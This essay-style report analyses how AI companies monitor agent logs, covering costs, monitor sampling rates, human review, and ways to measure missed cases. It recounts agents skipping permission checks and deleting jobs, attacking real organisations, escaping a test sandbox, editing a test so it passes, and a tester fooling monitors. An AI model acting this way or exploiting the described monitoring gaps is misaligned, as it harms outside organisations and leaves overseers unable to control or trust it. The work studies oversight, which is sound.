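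Even an AI monitor costs more when it has to rule on each action, because it rereads the log every time. If an agent takes 40 actions, each adding 500 tokens, a monitor that rereads everything before each action processes 410,000 tokens instead of 20,000. With verdicts of 100 tokens, this costs $0.86 at Sonnet's prices, or about $0.13 with Anthropic's discount for text that its servers have recently processed. Reading the log once, after the agent has finished, costs $0.025. That reading also covers the whole log, including "no need to mention the test", which a monitor ruling on the billing agent's edit would not yet have seen.

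Human approval is much slower. If the million logs arrive every week, reading the 1,090 flags takes 1,145 hours, or about 29 people working full time. With fewer reviewers, the queue and the agents' waiting time keep growing. If people must approve every output, their reading time also limits how much time an agent can save. Lijo gives the example of GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks, on which experts take 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review one. Even an agent that finished instantly could make this work at most 3.7 times faster.

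Whether to stop an agent on a flag depends on the monitor's precision:

break-even precision = cost of a false stop / (cost of a false stop + damage that a correct stop prevents)

If a false stop costs $20 and a correct one prevents $1,000 of damage, stopping saves money on average at any precision above 2%, so a monitor with 8% precision is good enough. If the damage is only $100, precision has to exceed 17%. False stops can also do harm by disturbing the agent's reasoning. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) tested what happens when a monitor marks a step as doubtful and the model continues from there. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, false flags spoiled enough correct reasoning that a monitor needed a precision of 56% to 59% to do more good than harm.

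It is also harder to predict how well a blocking rule will work. Chatrath and colleagues point out that a company can test many rules for later review on the same stored runs, because the agent has already finished. An interruption changes what the agent does next, so the company has to run or simulate the agent again under each rule.

Later review works best when the company can undo the damage. If the billing program overcharges 200 customers a day by $10 and a reviewer finds out after three days, the shop owes $6,000 in refunds. But if the agent has deleted the only copy of the billing records, the reviewer can only find out what happened. A company could hold flagged actions that it cannot undo, such as deletions and payments, until someone has read the logs, and review the other flagged actions later. If such actions made up 1% of the flags in the example, people would have to spend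 about 11 hours reading about 11 logs before the agents could continue.

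## Records of review at AI companies

The figure of 50 flagged logs a week in the cost example is based on Anthropic, where people read about that many. Anthropic described its reviewing in a Risk Report of 14 August 2026. Other records from that year describe what happened when agents misbehaved.

### From the monitors to the reviewers

At Anthropic, two AI monitors read logs from inside the company after the agents have acted. Their coverage varies by type of traffic. The table is based on a security blog's account of the company's risk report, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

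| Internal traffic | Monitor | Share it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Output with a chain of thought, from the common programs for running agents | Claude Opus 4.6, which sees only what the model wrote | All |
| Output with a chain of thought and signs of tool use | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% |
| Actions with real effects by the common coding agents | Claude Opus 4.8, which also sees the prompt | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.2% |
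| Everything else | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.02%, not consistently |

The first monitor reads a lot of reasoning but doesn't see the user's request. It might therefore flag the billing agent's edit even if the user had written "The discount is over, update the test", or pass the edit even if the user had forbidden any change to the tests. The second monitor can catch both mistakes, but it covers much less of the traffic.

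Another automated stage removes flags that look like false alarms, and a model summarises the rest. Anthropic's AI control researchers, who work on limiting the harm a misaligned model could do, then read roughly 50 logs a week.

Pistillo and colleagues combined two Anthropic publications to estimate how many transcripts there are each week. The monitors flag about 100,000 a week, and Anthropic puts the flag rate at one to two per thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million. People read about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, or at most about one in a million of all transcripts.

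Anthropic has not published the total, and the estimate uses two rounded figures. Both cover only its most-used internal platform, so including agents elsewhere would raise the estimate. If the flag rate refers only to transcripts that a monitor read, including the rest would also raise the estimate.

People have little reason to read 50 million mostly harmless logs, and reading even the flagged ones would take about 2,600 full-time reviewers if a typical log took 63 minutes, as in the cost example. But because people read only a tiny share, the automated filter makes almost all the decisions. Suppose 100 of a week's 100,000 flagged logs are bad. If the filter did no better than chance, the reviewers would see no bad logs in 95% of weeks.

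Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much better than chance the filter does, and Anthropic may not know. Pistillo and colleagues quote the report's statement that Anthropic "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps". In recursive summarisation, a model summarises parts of a long record and then summarises the summaries. A first summary of the billing log might read, "The agent found that a full fix meant rewriting three functions, and changed the expected total in the test instead." A second might keep only "The agent resolved a failing billing test", and a reviewer who saw that version would probably not investigate further.

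Three days after publishing the April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic narrowed a claim about its testing of the monitors. It clarified that its red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat a safeguard) had covered only one key component of the monitoring system.

In October, METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. A reviewer can find an argument for safety weak and still think that present models are unlikely to do great harm. Anthropic made a similar distinction when it raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" but said that its arguments probably still supported "very low".

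Anthropic also acknowledges in the report that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. It describes them only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search indexes and training data. Lanham kept her tests of authenticity offline in 2022 for a similar reason.

### Logs that no monitor read

In one incident in the report, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started sub-agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs and deleted the others by mistake, but it cannot confirm this. A log of the sub-agent's chain of thought might have shown what it intended to delete.

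Sampling also leaves gaps. According to rud.is, the hacking incidents behind the higher risk rating all happened on traffic of which the monitor reads 0.2%. If an incident produces ten transcripts and the monitor samples each independently, it has a 2% chance of reading at least one. That chance would reach 50% only if the incident produced about 350 transcripts. A better monitor would hardly help, because coverage is by far the smallest factor in the end-to-end formula.

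In 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had attacked real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations in which the models turned out to have internet access. In a letter to the company, the office of US Representative Casar complained that the earliest incident then known had happened in April and gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began checking its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office wrote that it saw no sign that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

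While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set that its first check had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage selected the 9.2 million (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. In the second, Claude read those transcripts and found the same four incidents.

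The two stages make a search of this size affordable. If each transcript had 20,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5.5 could read 9.2 million of them for about $230,000 at the discounted price, while reading all 481 million would cost $12 million. The saving depends on knowing what to look for. A search for web addresses can find an agent that went online, but it would miss the billing agent's remark about the quicker route.

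Stored transcripts also let Anthropic check for misuse after its filters had been off. For eleven months, a setting disabled the biological-weapons filters on traffic from outside contractors who rate and test its models, and stopped the system from recording what the filters would have flagged. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude Sonnet 5 later reviewed every message the contractors had sent and marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. After the company excluded those and authorised red-teaming, 62 remained, and it found no worrying misuse in them. Keeping raw logs, rather than only flags, lets a company run a better monitor over them later.

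At the end of August 2026, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models. It had also added a classifier to its riskier training environments, and had modified the classifier so that it would not encourage models to evade it. The company is building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, which contributed to the incident with the deleted jobs.

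### A tester in the model's place

Those gaps were accidental. In early 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic, acting in place of an AI model, to test whether an agent could create one on purpose. According to METR's June 2026 progress report, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that defeating the monitors would be very hard for current models.

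The notes correspond to a model's chain of thought, so this is some of the best practical evidence for Lanham's proposal. A capable opponent could beat monitors that saw only its actions, but they would probably have caught the opponent if they had read its planning. This conclusion assumes that a model would have to write its planning down, as the researcher chose to do. It is also based on one person's attempt against a subset of the monitoring systems.

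GPT-6 Astra, released that September, makes the assumption less safe for later models. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra could solve much longer mathematics problems without writing anything first. Planning an attack on a monitor is a different skill from competition mathematics, but if models can do more of that planning without writing it down, METR's result would overstate how soon a monitor would catch them.

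The August report also cautions that Anthropic's models may understand how the company oversees them better than its researchers believe, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. If so, Anthropic has less reason to assume that a model could not exploit a gap. Pistillo and colleagues report that agents at OpenAI have already launched deployments that ran without monitoring.

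### Two incidents at OpenAI

In September 2026, an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot that it should not have been able to access. Pistillo and colleagues give the company's timeline of the incident.

| Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|
| The monitor flags the behaviour | Within 15 minutes |
| A person begins reviewing | 3 minutes |
| OpenAI stops the run | 2.5 hours |

If the last interval started when the review began, the whole sequence took up to 2 hours and 48 minutes, almost 90% of it after the review had started. An instant monitor would have saved at most 15 minutes. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 900 actions in 2.5 hours. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's account of an earlier incident that reviewers should dismiss a flag quickly or pause the agent within 30 minutes.

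Routine review at Anthropic is slower because it is meant more to find problems in the record than to stop them as they happen. People almost always read a selected transcript within a week of its creation, and within a few days when a model is newly deployed.

Pistillo and colleagues warn that a surge of flags could overwhelm reviewers. At 50 flags a week, reviewers would need 100 weeks to read 5,000 flags from one incident. But this backlog may never form. Anthropic's reviewers already leave about 99,950 flags unread each week, so the filter would more likely discard the extra flags too. Pistillo and colleagues want governments to treat lengthening review times as a warning sign, but review times could stay short while people read a smaller share of the flags.

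The earlier incident happened in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped their closed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its August report, METR counted about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Reading them at one minute each would take a person 29 weeks of full-time work.

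Researchers from METR and Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI's offices. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, as Charnock and colleagues report. An investigator who works this way relies on AI summaries of logs too numerous to check. Reading a random sample of the original logs would at least show how often the agents made mistakes.

METR examined the agents' reasoning as well as their behaviour, and judged that they seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. A break-in could look much the same with either motive, but the motive matters to a developer who wants to prevent another one. Better protection of the answers would stop an agent from stealing them, but it would not remove the reason to break in if the agent wanted to know how it would be scored.

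The investigators could not confirm the motive by experiment because they could not query the model. With access, they could have removed a stated reason from an agent's reasoning, let the agent continue from there, and counted how often it still attacked. In a study by Levy and colleagues, readers did barely better than chance when they judged from the text alone which step had led to which.

In one incident described by Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 was working in what it took for a test when it recognised that publishing a certain software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real. It then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation", in Anthropic's words, and published the package. Someone who saw only the action might conclude that the model had set out to harm strangers, but its reasoning makes the attack look like a mistake about where it was.

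The office of Rep. Casar drew a less comforting conclusion. Its letter had asked for evidence from outside the transcripts to rule out that a model was arguing itself out of a correct conclusion. That worry is justified, since a model set on finishing the task might have decided its surroundings weren't real because this removed the obstacle, much as the models in Howe and Carroll's experiment argued that forbidden behaviour complied with their rules. The written belief would read the same whether the model reached it this way or from the evidence. To test this, a developer could return the model to that point with clear evidence that the surroundings are real and see whether it stops.

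### Who may read the raw traces

Anthropic's monitors read text that is mostly hidden from its customers. Since Claude Opus 4, the company has shown summaries of its models' reasoning by default, partly to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the company's outputs. Claude Fable 5 also writes passages that resemble reasoning between its actions. When one of these passages is 50 to 500 tokens long, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, replaces it with a shorter paraphrase.

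To test these defences, Anthropic trained models on transcripts from its own service and measured how much the models improved. The gains fell clearly in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. The test measured how much the defences hinder a competitor who trains on the transcripts. A customer who runs a monitor over an agent's logs may also lose information, for instance if the paraphrase of "Changing the number in the test is much quicker" leaves out the comparison.

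Anthropic keeps no logs for some customers. It intends to keep data from the use of its most capable models for 30 days, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. The company says it caught several attacks this way, including some in which an attacker used a stolen account against the customer who owned it. Customers who chose Anthropic because it kept no logs would have to give that up.

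Developers do not always hold the logs of their own models. In late July, the UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, which had internet access and ran without their normal safeguards. In ten runs, models took unprompted action against real targets. Of the 19 actions, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. These actions were Anthropic's main reason for raising its risk rating, but the company had not yet read the transcripts when it published its report.

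Outside researchers had little access at first, but it has grown quickly. For its March 2026 review, METR received an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR says the companies' redactions to it removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. By October, six METR researchers had employee-level access at Anthropic, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

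Giving an evaluator more access does not always give the public more evidence. Pistillo and colleagues point to METR's autumn assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which they call the most extensive independent assessment so far. Readers of the published version cannot see most of the decisive evidence. A planned check of how much computing power the company uses for safety was also dropped midway.

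Charnock and colleagues propose terms that would make such gaps easier to see. Evaluators' access would include agent logs, and the company would have to give a reason each time it refused access. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter and state whether any redaction affects the conclusions. Serious problems that a company left unresolved would go to its board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government.

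For now, the public depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose. Mowshowitz found the August report moderately reassuring overall, presuming that Anthropic had not left out the worst without saying so. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, but not that the company would admit all of them.

### Planting known flaws

Companies cannot use these records to calculate their miss rate, the share of bad logs that both monitors and people miss, because they know only about the bad logs that somebody found. A bad log can be missed at any of several points, and a miss at each point leaves different evidence.

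| How a bad log escapes | What the company still has |
|---|---|
| The agent runs outside the logging system | The damage, if anyone notices it |
| The monitor's sample skips the log | A transcript that nobody has read |
| The monitor reads the log and passes it | A transcript with a reassuring verdict |
| The filter discards the flag | A flag among some 100,000 that week |
| A person reads the log and clears it | A second reassuring verdict |

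The known misses were found through missing jobs, another company's disclosure and the gathering of transcripts for METR. Counting them gives only a minimum for the total number of misses. The 50 logs that people read each week don't help much in estimating that total, because the filter picked them.

Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, and counting those that nobody catches. Because the company knows how many flaws were planted, it can work out what share went unnoticed. US law already requires something similar of clinical laboratories, which must process samples whose results only the regulator knows, or face sanctions.

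Apollo Research planted failures of varying severity in real agent logs to measure what Anthropic's and OpenAI's automatic monitors of agent actions would miss. This tested only the monitors, and Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers at later stages.

At Anthropic's volumes, a single test would struggle to measure both the filter and the reviewers. If the filter chose flags at random, it would pass one in 2,000 to a person, so testers would need 40,000 correctly flagged planted logs to put 20 in front of the reviewers. A working filter should pass on a much larger share of the planted logs, and the test would measure that share. But if almost none reached the reviewers, the test would show little about how well they judge.

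The company could therefore run a second test by adding planted logs directly to the reviewers' queue. If five of the 50 logs that people read each week were planted, the company would have 100 verdicts on planted logs after 20 weeks, and the test would take up a tenth of the reviewers' time. If the reviewers caught 80, their true recall on logs of that kind would probably lie between 71% and 87%. The company would have to repeat both tests for each new model, since results may not carry over. OpenAI's sandbagging monitor, for example, did far worse on Astra than on Sol.

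Testers also have to choose what reasoning to log with each planted flaw. If they add a backdoor to the code but keep the agent's original, innocent reasoning, they measure how well reviewers judge actions. Writing an admission into the reasoning makes the flaw easy to find. Testers could plant each flaw in both forms, at random, and compare how often reviewers miss each form. If reviewers missed 60% of the flaws with innocent reasoning and 10% of those with an admission, then seeing the admission would have lowered that company's miss rate by 50 percentage points. The comparison would not show how often a real agent makes such an admission.
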